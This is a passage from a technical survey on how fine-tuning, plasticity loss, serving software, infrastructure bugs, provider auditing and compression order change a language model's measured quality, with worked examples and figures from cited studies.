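*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reports that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes a model "sharper", meaning that its loss rises more steeply when the weights move, and that this worsens forgetting in fine-tuning. The learning rate schedule may therefore matter as well as the number of tokens. The small models of Springer and colleagues all ended at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in final rates cannot explain their trend. But longer runs also spend more updates at low rates, so those experiments do not fully separate the effect of the schedule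 from that of the token count.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some independent support. It examines whether small disturbances during fine-tuning send copies of a model towards different solutions. For OLMo models fine-tuned on GSM8K, longer pretraining could make the outcome less stable. This instability is related to sensitivity but is not evidence of lower accuracy.

### Measuring the ability to learn

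As well as losing existing skills, a model can lose plasticity, its ability to learn new material from further training. Tests of existing skills can't detect this loss because it shows only when someone trains the model on something new.

The usual measurement trains copies of the model, saved at different times, on the same new task with the same budget and plots the loss as each one learns. Suppose that an earlier and a later copy give these losses at five equally spaced points:

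| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 13.15 |
| Later copy | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 14.25 |

Both copies end at a loss of 2.7, but the later copy learned more slowly, and the area under its loss curve is 8% larger. A copy that already has some ability at the task starts at a lower loss, which makes the area smaller even if the copy learns no faster, so the starting loss belongs in the report too.

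Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, used this method on eight models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded the area under the loss curve and discarded the copy. The main model therefore never trained on Vietnamese, and the task was new to it at every test.

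Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-weight model improved until the seventh. Larger models also benefited more from the other languages before declining, but the changes were small. The area fell by more than 1.5% in the largest model and by 0.5% in the one with 53 million weights. The researchers had to limit their more frequent tests to points after Chinese, German and Russian, because differences between the languages would otherwise have obscured the trend.

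They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size multiplies T by 2^0.827, or about 1.77, so larger models last longer, but not in proportion to their size. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion tokens for 7 billion. These estimates roughly fit the results of Springer and colleagues, who saw problems in a 1-billion-weight model above 2.5 trillion tokens and none in a 7-billion-weight model at 3 trillion.

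If the formula held at larger sizes, some released models, such as Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, would already be past the turning point. But the estimate for 7 billion weights extends the formula to a model 22 times larger than any the researchers tested, and even within the tested range, two of the eight models fit it poorly. The formula also predicts only when the decline begins, and a model that takes 1% longer to learn a language would still be usable.

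The decline also occurred without abrupt switches between languages. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a steady mixture of all eight languages, those models became slower at learning Vietnamese. The researchers looked for a cause in the size of the weights, in units that had become nearly inactive, and in parts of the attention mechanism that focused too narrowly or too broadly. None of these tracked the decline across all the models.

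### A bottleneck at the output

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trace part of the problem to the output layer. This layer holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary and scores each token by comparing its vector with the model's internal state. During training, the correction for a wrong prediction passes back through the same vectors before it reaches the rest of the network.

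The correction, g, is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others, minus the probabilities that the model gave. Ren and colleagues measure how much of it gets through:

transmission = ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

W is the table of token vectors, and the ratio is averaged over the tokens of a task. Suppose the model gives the right token and one wrong token a probability of 0.5 each, so g is 0.5 for the right token and −0.5 for the wrong one. The signal passed back is then half the difference between their vectors. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the transmission is 1. If earlier training has moved the second vector to (0.8, 0.6), much closer to the first, the transmission is only 0.2. The model's error is the same in both cases, but in the second, the layers that would have to learn to distinguish the tokens receive a much weaker signal.

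Ren and colleagues measured transmission while training a model on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed. Transmission fell for three unrelated tasks (maths problems, programming and general questions), with no similar decline for medical text. Later copies of the model also learned those three tasks more slowly, but learned more medical text as easily as before.

The researchers then put the original output layer back before teaching the new tasks. This recovered part of the lost learning speed, and restoring the last four layers as well helped only a little more. Across models, tasks and saved copies, the restored layer tended to help more where transmission had fallen further (rank correlation 0.83, or 0.73 for the unrelated tasks alone). Because restoring the output layer improved learning, the experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation alone would be.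 They describe the layer as an important source of lost plasticity but not the only one.

The slower learning after medical training may not be the same loss as in the multilingual study. It appeared after 100 million tokens on one subject, while even a single cycle of languages had 40 billion. The medical training may mainly have specialised the model, whereas the small multilingual models slowed down despite broad and varied data. A test with only one new task could not distinguish specialisation from a broader slowdown in learning. Using one task close to the recent training and another far from it would help.

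A sequence of ordinary tuning stages might have a similar effect. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's score on a future task, after a fixed amount of training, fell from 71.0 to 60.7 over four stages. The figures cover one model family, have no error ranges and come with little explanation of the scores, so they are only weak evidence.

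### What the test has to record

The score on the old skill after the extra stage is the obvious measurement, but it can mislead by itself. Suppose that three models start at 80% on an old skill and then receive the same 200 updates on a new task:

| | Model A | Model B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old skill after the stage | 79% | 62% | 78% |
| New task after the stage | 31% | 70% | 69% |
| Updates needed to reach 70% on the new task | 900 | 200 | 210 |
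| Old skill at that point | 66% | 62% | 78% |
| Further updates needed to restore the old skill to 78% | 150 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, A keeps its old skill better than B does, mainly because A had hardly learned anything from the further training. By the time A had mastered the new task, it had lost 14 points on the old one. B learns as fast as the control, and a short repair restores what it lost. A company that can run the repair would probably prefer B, but neither model suits a company that plans to fine-tune once and use the result immediately.

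The test has to record how much skill the model keeps, how much training it needs to learn something new, and how much it needs to recover what it lost. It has to measure the loss of skill both after a fixed number of updates and at equal performance on the new task. Recovery needs a limit, so that a skill that does not return within, say, 200 updates counts as not recovered instead of being left out of the average.

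The control is a model that receives exactly the same stage, and for a changed model the natural choice is its baseline. The useful figure is the difference between their losses:

extra loss = (tested model before − after) − (control before − after)

In one of Sheikh's replications, on Nemotron 3 Nano, the harsh instruction stage cut the drilled model's accuracy from 93.4% to 22.3%, a loss of 71 points. The once-trained model also lost 12 points, so repetition accounts for only about 59 of the 71.

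A poorly matched control can hide the problem altogether. In a 35-billion-weight Qwen model, the same stage left the drilled version at 50.8% and the once-trained version at 91.0%, with both continuing from their own adapters. The untrained base ended at 48.1%, but it had to start the stage with a new adapter, so using it as the control would make drilling look harmless.

The choice of stage depends on what training the model will go through later. Ordinary instruction tuning at an ordinary learning rate gives the best estimate of what users would lose. A harsher stage can reveal fragility with far fewer updates, but its results don't predict the size of that loss. Both should run on copies, as in the Vietnamese test, so that the original model stays unchanged. Small adapters make this affordable. All the runs that Sheikh reports, including the replications on other models, cost about $2,400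 in computing at list prices. Part of the budget should go to repeating the model's preparation as well as the later stage, because the large differences in Sheikh's results were between training runs, and asking one trained model more questions would not have revealed them.

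## Stability of the deployed model

Compression and training change a model's weights, but the answers users get also depend on the serving stack, which is the software, hardware and settings used to run the model. A company can change any part of this stack without changing the weights. Two services with identical weights can therefore perform differently, and a single service's performance can change from one week to the next.

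### Why the same request can get different answers

Some variation is deliberate, because most services sample their answers at random. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so it should in principle give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

In practice the answer can still vary, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

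Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the calculation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the next token's log-probabilities fluctuated around an average. They attribute such fluctuations to batching and to differences between the machines that handle successive requests. The shifts are small, but like those from compression, they can change the model's output when two options are almost equally likely.

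The text that reaches the model can also differ from what the user typed. Software inserts the message into a chat template, which marks who is speaking. A product may add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the user usually doesn't see.

### Caching and quantised agents

An agent resends its whole conversation to the server at every step. To save time, most servers store and reuse the intermediate results for the part they have already processed, which is called prefix caching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tests whether prefix caching changes the answers, using 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each. The requests ran one at a time at temperature zero, so neither random sampling nor batching could cause differences.

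Without prefix caching, repeated runs matched in every token and every log-probability. With it, many runs departed from the uncached version. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, with the agent figures averaged over ten task orders:

| Weights | Agent tasks that changed | Single maths answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 45.4% |
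| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% |

A single different token counted as a change, so these are not failure rates. On the maths problems, caching changed whether the answer was correct in only 20 of 1,300 comparisons. It made 13 answers correct and 7 incorrect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents solved too few tasks to show whether caching affected their success.

Quantisation probably has this effect mainly by making the disturbance from caching larger, rather than by making more decisions close. Close decisions were only about 1.2 times as common at 3 bits as at 16, but caching changed the lead of the top token 4.9 times as much. The researchers then converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers, which kept the rounded values but let the computer use its 16-bit routines. This reduced the share of changed tasks from 81.9% to 33.4%. Most of the increase therefore came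 from the way llama.cpp calculates with 4-bit weights, and other software might not have the same problem.

llama.cpp also keeps a separate store of whole conversations, switched on by default. With this store on, 31 of 80 tasks differed between two identical cached runs of the 4-bit model. With it off, only one did. Switching it off raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, whereas recomputing every prompt took 0.871 seconds. A developer who needs to reproduce a failure can therefore remove much of this variation cheaply, but has to know that the setting exists.

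### Tool calls that get lost in the software

Mistakes in a chat template can do far more damage than rounding. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model in vLLM, a popular serving program. On a test with about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while vLLM initially produced 218.

The post traces the gap to three faults. vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. When an earlier message was empty, the template put a fragment of program data into the prompt. vLLM also discarded some usable tool calls because their identifiers did not exactly follow the expected format.

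Moonshot had already noticed such problems elsewhere. In Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the company reports that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across providers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a wider set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier:

- A parameter check confirms that the provider enforces the required settings, such as a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning. Wrong settings had caused a significant share of the odd scores that users reported. A provider has to pass this check before the other tests begin.
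- A long-output test uses competition maths from AIME 2025, with 32 attempts per problem and up to 98,304 tokens per answer. Moonshot chose it to expose caching bugs and quantisation damage that short tests hide, which fits the large AIME losses that Yao and colleagues found after 4-bit rounding.
- A tool test measures whether the provider's model calls tools on the right requests and whether the arguments have a valid format.

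The verifier also includes two image tests and a programming test. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

The tool test scores the timing of calls with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's calls that were appropriate) and recall (the share of appropriate calls that the model made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After the repairs, the model on vLLM made 1,325 calls. The published percentages imply that about 1,086 of them were appropriate, out of about 1,274 that it should have made. Precision was therefore 82%, recall 85% and F1 83.6%. The timing of calls needs its own score because validity alone can mislead:

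| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |
| Moonshot Turbo | 1,301 | 1,301 | 100% |
| vLLM before repairs | 248 | 218 | 88% |
| vLLM after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |

The repairs lowered the share of valid calls but more than quadrupled their number. (The post's text gives 971 valid calls instead of 1,007.) Some remaining errors were calls to tools not offered in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can write, and it also corrects old identifiers before the model reads them. The service's results therefore reflect this extra software as well as the model's weights.

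In its launch post, Moonshot reports scores for the newer Kimi K2.6 only on its own service, including 98.4% on AIME. It describes differences from other providers as widespread but gives no figures. Independent results would be more convincing because Moonshot competes with these providers. The company has published most of the test so that others can run it.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

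A developer can also introduce errors when serving its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September.
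- From 25 August to 2 September, a wrong setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- On 25 or 26 August (the post gives both dates), a change to token selection exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware. The most probable token could then drop out of consideration. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

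The compiler bug had been present for some time. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished at temperature zero and added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation ran at 16 bits and others at 32, which could produce different results for which token was most probable. They corrected this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate search for the top tokens. That fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

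Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on small groups first. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that these tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

Detection would have been hard anyway because only a small share of requests were affected. If a fault ruins 0.8% of answers, the average score falls by at most 0.8 points. Yet about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few users had a much worse experience than average.

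Anthropic then developed tests that better tell working implementations from broken ones and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters, switched to an exact search for the top tokens, and planned better tools for investigating complaints.

### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the next series of complaints to changes made to Claude Code and two related products in March and April 2026, not to the servers. The API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, was unaffected, so a test that called the models directly would not have detected the problems.

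| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive |
| System prompt limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse programming, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

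Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at lower reasoning effort. The company accepted this in return for speed, but later decided that it had made the wrong choice.

The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

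The new system prompt set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for most final answers. Several weeks of testing showed no loss on the evaluations Anthropic had chosen. Engineers found a 3% drop only when they used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the system prompt changes. Changes that might lower quality will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. It is also improving its automated code review. In a retrospective trial, Claude Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

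Both accounts come from Anthropic, the company responsible, but they are unusually detailed. In both years, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests confirmed it.

### Comparing a service with the original weights

Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, but if a model's weights are public they can compare the provider's answers with answers from the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They collect several answers to each prompt from both sources and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. With S as the average count, the distance is:

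distance = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 24, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 18. The distance is 20 + 24 − (2 × 18) = 8. If both sources gave answers with the same probabilities, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. We can check whether a distance of 8 could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time.

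The test detected a typical modification, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77% of the time when it used ten answers to each of about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged a service only if it differed from the published weights at both 32 and 16 bits, and 11 of the 31 did. One of them, Llama-3-8B from the company Perplexity, was about as far from the original weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

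A flagged service is different but not necessarily worse. In a programming test, distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between services. The audit is two years old, so it is weak evidence about the same providers today.

Chauvin and colleagues wanted a check cheap enough to run every hour. They send the model a single letter, request one token, and compare the average log-probabilities of the most likely tokens with earlier averages. They tested the method on 290 slightly altered models. It scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues and 50% for guessing. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

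The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. It is so sensitive that new hardware or software can trigger it even when the weights are the same. Over four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services. At the provider Fireworks, for example, they found nine likely changes across services tracked for a combined 4.1 years, though these may not have been changes to the models. The method also requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

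When a service returns only text, an auditor can compare its answers with those from a local copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that typically generates 100 local answers for each answer from the service, then ranks the service's answer among them by its probability under the local model. If the two models match, every rank is equally likely.

A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. If it diverts 5% of requests, the averages barely change because the other 95% of answers are genuine. Honest providers also use different temperatures and system prompts, and the effects can look like those of a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes substitution from changed settings by looking for a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. A changed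 setting would instead shift all the answers somewhat. The paper reports that this method detects low rates of substitution with few queries and few false alarms.

### Failures that happen only sometimes

A service that fails rarely can pass a short test by luck. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 calls is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%.

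| Calls | Chance of missing a 0.5% failure rate | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 86% |
| 20 | 90% | 36% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 600 | 5% | almost 0 |

A service with 100,000 calls a day and a 0.5% failure rate would fail about 500 times a day, but a tester would need to make about 600 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, first with 3 answers per prompt and then with up to 100. Gemma-3N-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 in the short test. In the long test, their failure rates implied about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,820 for GPT-OSS. Broadwater concludes that short tests hide large differences in reliability.

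The number of repetitions cannot explain this contrast, because more answers make an estimate more precise but don't raise the expected failure rate. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe answer, 0.5 for one that doesn't clearly refuse, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. Gemma's answers in the long test would score about 0.88 by this rule, well below 0.978. Something else must have differed, perhaps how Broadwater combined the scores. In the companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), three answers per prompt already gave failure rates of about 7 to 11% for three models and 32% for the fourth.

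The failure rates also depend on the definition of failure, which included gibberish and answers that gave no harmful instructions but never explicitly refused. When only harmful answers were counted, the rates were 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, according to an AI judge. The companion paper reports more failures at higher temperatures, but the other paper reports little change in three models and a fall from 8% to 3% in GPT-OSS.

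Repeated sampling is still the only way to find a prompt that a model usually, but not always, handles safely. Broadwater found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. But the calculation above assumes that every call carries the same risk. If one prompt in 200 always fails and the others never do, repeating one of the others 600 times will not reveal the failures. With a budget of 1,800 calls, a tester could try 1,800 prompts once each to estimate the overall failure rate, or 90 prompts 20 times each to find unstable ones. The second plan makes more sense for prompts where even one bad answer would be serious.

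### Which version the test covered

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the build tested. A developer may test a model at full precision and release a heavily compressed version, and users then assume that version has passed the same tests. Ferrara asks developers to state the precision and configuration they tested, and to retest compressed builds with open-ended questions in several languages.

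He also mentions that laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers advanced AI models, increasingly depend on model evaluations. He doesn't cite a provision of either law that lets a developer rely on a full-precision test for a compressed build, so his article doesn't establish what the two laws now require. It does make a reasonable case for requiring more precise records.

The label on a file is not precise enough for such a record. Ferrara reports that labels understated the compression of the builds he examined by a factor of 3 to 14, though he does not explain the calculation. Singh and colleagues found that two builds of Llama-3.2-1B with the same nominal precision behaved differently. An exact identifier, such as a checksum, would remove this ambiguity.

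Anthropic's incidents suggest that recording the exact build is not enough, because the faults lay in the servers and the product. A useful record would also name the serving program and its version, the chat template, the sampling and cache settings, and any system prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* likewise recommends reporting the software version and cache settings with every evaluation.

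Fully evaluating every configuration would take a lot of work, since five levels of precision, three serving programs and two cache settings already make 30 combinations for one model. A developer could run the full evaluation on the most common combination and compare the others with it using a test of log-probabilities, which takes little compute. Only those that differed by more than a limit set in advance would need further testing. Product changes would still need tests through the product itself, including long sessions with breaks of over an hour.

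## Testing several changes in sequence

Before a model reaches users, it may go through fine-tuning, an extension to longer inputs, compression and installation in a serving stack. Most of the studies above changed one thing at a time. Their results predict the combined effect only if each change does the same damage regardless of which changes came before it.

### When changes interact

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and then rounds both the original and the fine-tuned version to 4 bits. These are the scores, in per cent:

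| | 16-bit | 4-bit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 79 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 84 | 78 | 6 |

Fine-tuning alone gains 4 points and quantisation alone costs 1, so separate tests would lead the developer to expect 80 + 4 − 1 = 83%. The actual score is 78%. The other 5 points appear only in combination, and they are the interaction:

interaction = loss from quantising the fine-tuned model − loss from quantising the base model

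The calculation needs all four scores. In this example, a company that can only run 4-bit models would get a higher score by skipping the fine-tuning.

Two changes can also help more together than their separate effects suggest. *LinQuant* (2026) examines ways to reduce quantisation damage in models with a recurrent state. In Qwen3.5, rescaling certain values and rotating them could each have little effect alone, but together they removed most of the damage. Someone who tested them only separately might have discarded both. In the paper's controlled experiments, however, combined gains were typically smaller than the sum of the separate ones, probably because the repairs corrected some of the same errors.

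Separate tests sometimes predict the effect of combined changes. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained small models with weights, activations and stored attention data at different precisions. They treated each reduction in precision as shrinking the model's effective size by some factor, and multiplied the factors. If each of the three reductions left 90% of the effective size, all three together would leave 0.9³, or 73%. Factors estimated by changing one part at a time predicted the results of the combined runs about as well as factors estimated from those runs.

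That result concerns precision during training, so it is weak evidence about rounding a model after fine-tuning. It also shows that the size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Three losses of 10% add up to 30%, but the effects here multiply, giving a loss of 27% with no interaction on a multiplicative scale. A developer should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results. Percentage points are easiest to explain to users, but they can mislead when a score is near chance and has little room to fall.

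### The order of compression steps

Pruning and quantisation often go together, and developers have commonly assumed that their errors simply add up. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, proved that this assumption can fail. Take four weights, a rounding grid of whole numbers, and a pruning rule that keeps the two largest of the four:

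| Steps | Resulting weights | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 2.4, 1.6, 0 | 0 |
| Rounding only | 7, 2, 2, 0 | 0.8 |
| Pruning only | 7, 2.4, 0, 0 | 1.6 |
| Pruning, then rounding | 7, 2, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| Rounding, then pruning | 7, 0, 2, 0 | 2.8 |

The separate errors from pruning and rounding add up to 2.4. Pruning first keeps the combined error below that sum. Rounding first turns the values 2.4 and 1.6 into the same number, so pruning can then remove the wrong one, which raises the combined error above the sum.

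Harma and colleagues proved that pruning a model before quantizing it never causes more error in the weights than the sum of the errors from each step alone, provided that pruning removes the smallest weights and the largest weight sets the quantization grid. This guarantee covers only the weights. The model multiplies them by activations, which may have rounding errors of their own, so the combined error can still exceed the sum. Even with pruning first, they measured up to 13% additional error in perplexity.

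Pruning first may not always be best. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the weaker change before the stronger one. One test combined very light pruning (5%) with a method that rotates and rounds both weights and activations. The table shows how much higher perplexity was when they quantised first.

| Bits | Pruning individual weights (SparseGPT) | Pruning whole sublayers (SLEB) |
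|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 9.4 |

The order of pruning and quantisation hardly mattered down to 5 bits. At 4 bits, quantisation did far more damage than the light pruning, and quantising first was disastrous. A developer who compared the two orders at 8 bits and then released a 4-bit model would have relied on a result that no longer held. Kim and colleagues also found that pruning works much worse on rotated weights, but this cannot fully explain the jump in damage at 4 bits, because the method rotated the weights at every bit width.

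The same rule held with LoRA training added and with the pruning split into two stages. In language models, however, the better order often had a small advantage, measured mainly by perplexity. The rule is more useful for choosing which order to try first than for predicting what a compressed model can still do.

*A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj, 2025) tested longer sequences of changes on Qwen2.5-3B. The three changes were removing 30% of the neurons in one part of each layer, rounding the weights to 4 bits, and distilling knowledge from a 7-billion-weight model. The study tried all six possible orders, and each reduced the model from 5.9 gigabytes to 1.6. Google's Gemini scored whether the answers were correct and relevant, and an AI judge scored how well they followed the prompt's instructions. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

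| Order | Answer quality | Following the prompt | Clarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Prune, distil, quantise | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.0 |
| Distil, prune, quantise | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| Prune, quantise, distil | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| Distil, quantise, prune | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 53.4 |
| Quantise, distil, prune | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 24.1 |
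| Quantise, prune, distil | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 34.5 |

Testing each change separately would not have predicted these results. Applied alone, pruning lowered answer quality by 0.18, quantisation by 0.29 and distillation by 0.04. If these losses simply added up, the score would be 0.32, but the actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.73.

Chhawri and colleagues attribute the three collapses to early quantisation, which forced them to convert the rounded weights back to a trainable format before the next step. However, the third order in the table also required this conversion and did not collapse. Pruning came after quantisation in all three failures and before it in all three successes, which fits the other two studies. Still, quantisation alone raised perplexity only to 4.0, so a fault in the conversion may have contributed to the extreme failures.

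The clarity score, which averages fluency, readability and similarity to the context, did not detect the collapses, and the failed models scored slightly higher on it than the best model. The ranking of the three working orders is uncertain because the study covers one model and reports no repeated runs, and because the order that gave the best answers produced the model that followed the prompt least well. The evidence for pruning before quantising is much stronger than the evidence for distilling at any particular point in the sequence.

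### Quantising after long pretraining

Kumar and colleagues also examined whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to quantise. They pretrained 465 small models on up to 26 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the rise in loss when they rounded the weights afterwards:

rise in loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−bits / c)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants. Since a and b came out similar, the rise depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. Past a certain point, more pretraining would improve the 16-bit model but make the quantised one worse. Springer and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models after long pretraining.

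Later evidence points to the learning rate instead. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantised hundreds of saved copies of models from six open training projects. The models had up to 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, quantisation damage rose early in training, then stayed fairly steady for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. The damage rose sharply when the developers began to lower the learning rate.

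The researchers then separated the two causes by training a model with 160 million weights on different numbers of tokens, up to 100 billion, and lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. All the runs ended with comparable quantisation damage. With the learning-rate schedule from the 2024 study, they reproduced its result that damage grows with the number of tokens. With their own schedule, the growth disappeared at 160 million weights and was slower at 70 million. The amount of data may still matter somewhat, but much of the effect that Kumar and colleagues attribute to it in their formula probably comes from the schedule.

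Higher learning rates generally made models easier to quantise, as did averaging the weights of checkpoints saved during training. In one comparison, an averaged model did worse at 16 bits than models trained with the usual learning rate decay, but better than all of them at 3 bits. Choosing the best 16-bit model would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for 3-bit use. Because the learning rate usually falls later in training, a quantisation test on a checkpoint from midway through pretraining may overestimate how well the finished model will quantise.

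### Quantising after fine-tuning

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, provide a clear case of an interaction because they quantised both a fine-tuned model and a matched control. They used an effect in which a model picks up another model's preference from text that never mentions it. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained new copies on these numbers and controls on numbers from a neutral copy. They trained a third group on ordinary text about pandas until its preference was about as strong as the first group's.

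They then asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and measured the probability of "panda". HQQ and NF4 are 4-bit quantization methods that use no calibration data. Where two figures are given together, they come from two training runs.

| Training | 16-bit | 4-bit HQQ | 4-bit NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral numbers (controls) | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| Numbers from the panda model | 53%, 56% | 61%, 67% | 28%, 30% |
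| Text about pandas | 51%, 51% | 50%, 52% | 53%, 51% |

Quantisation barely affected the controls, so testing only them would have made either method look safe. In the models that had learned from numbers, HQQ strengthened the preference by about 8 to 11 points, while NF4 reduced it by about 26 points. The rounding errors of the two methods differed in size by only about 4%.

The arrangement of the errors mattered more than their size. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among neighbouring weights, the gap between the models and the controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its 16-bit value. Measuring the weights did not reveal the problem either, because both methods kept over 99% of the change from fine-tuning along its original direction.

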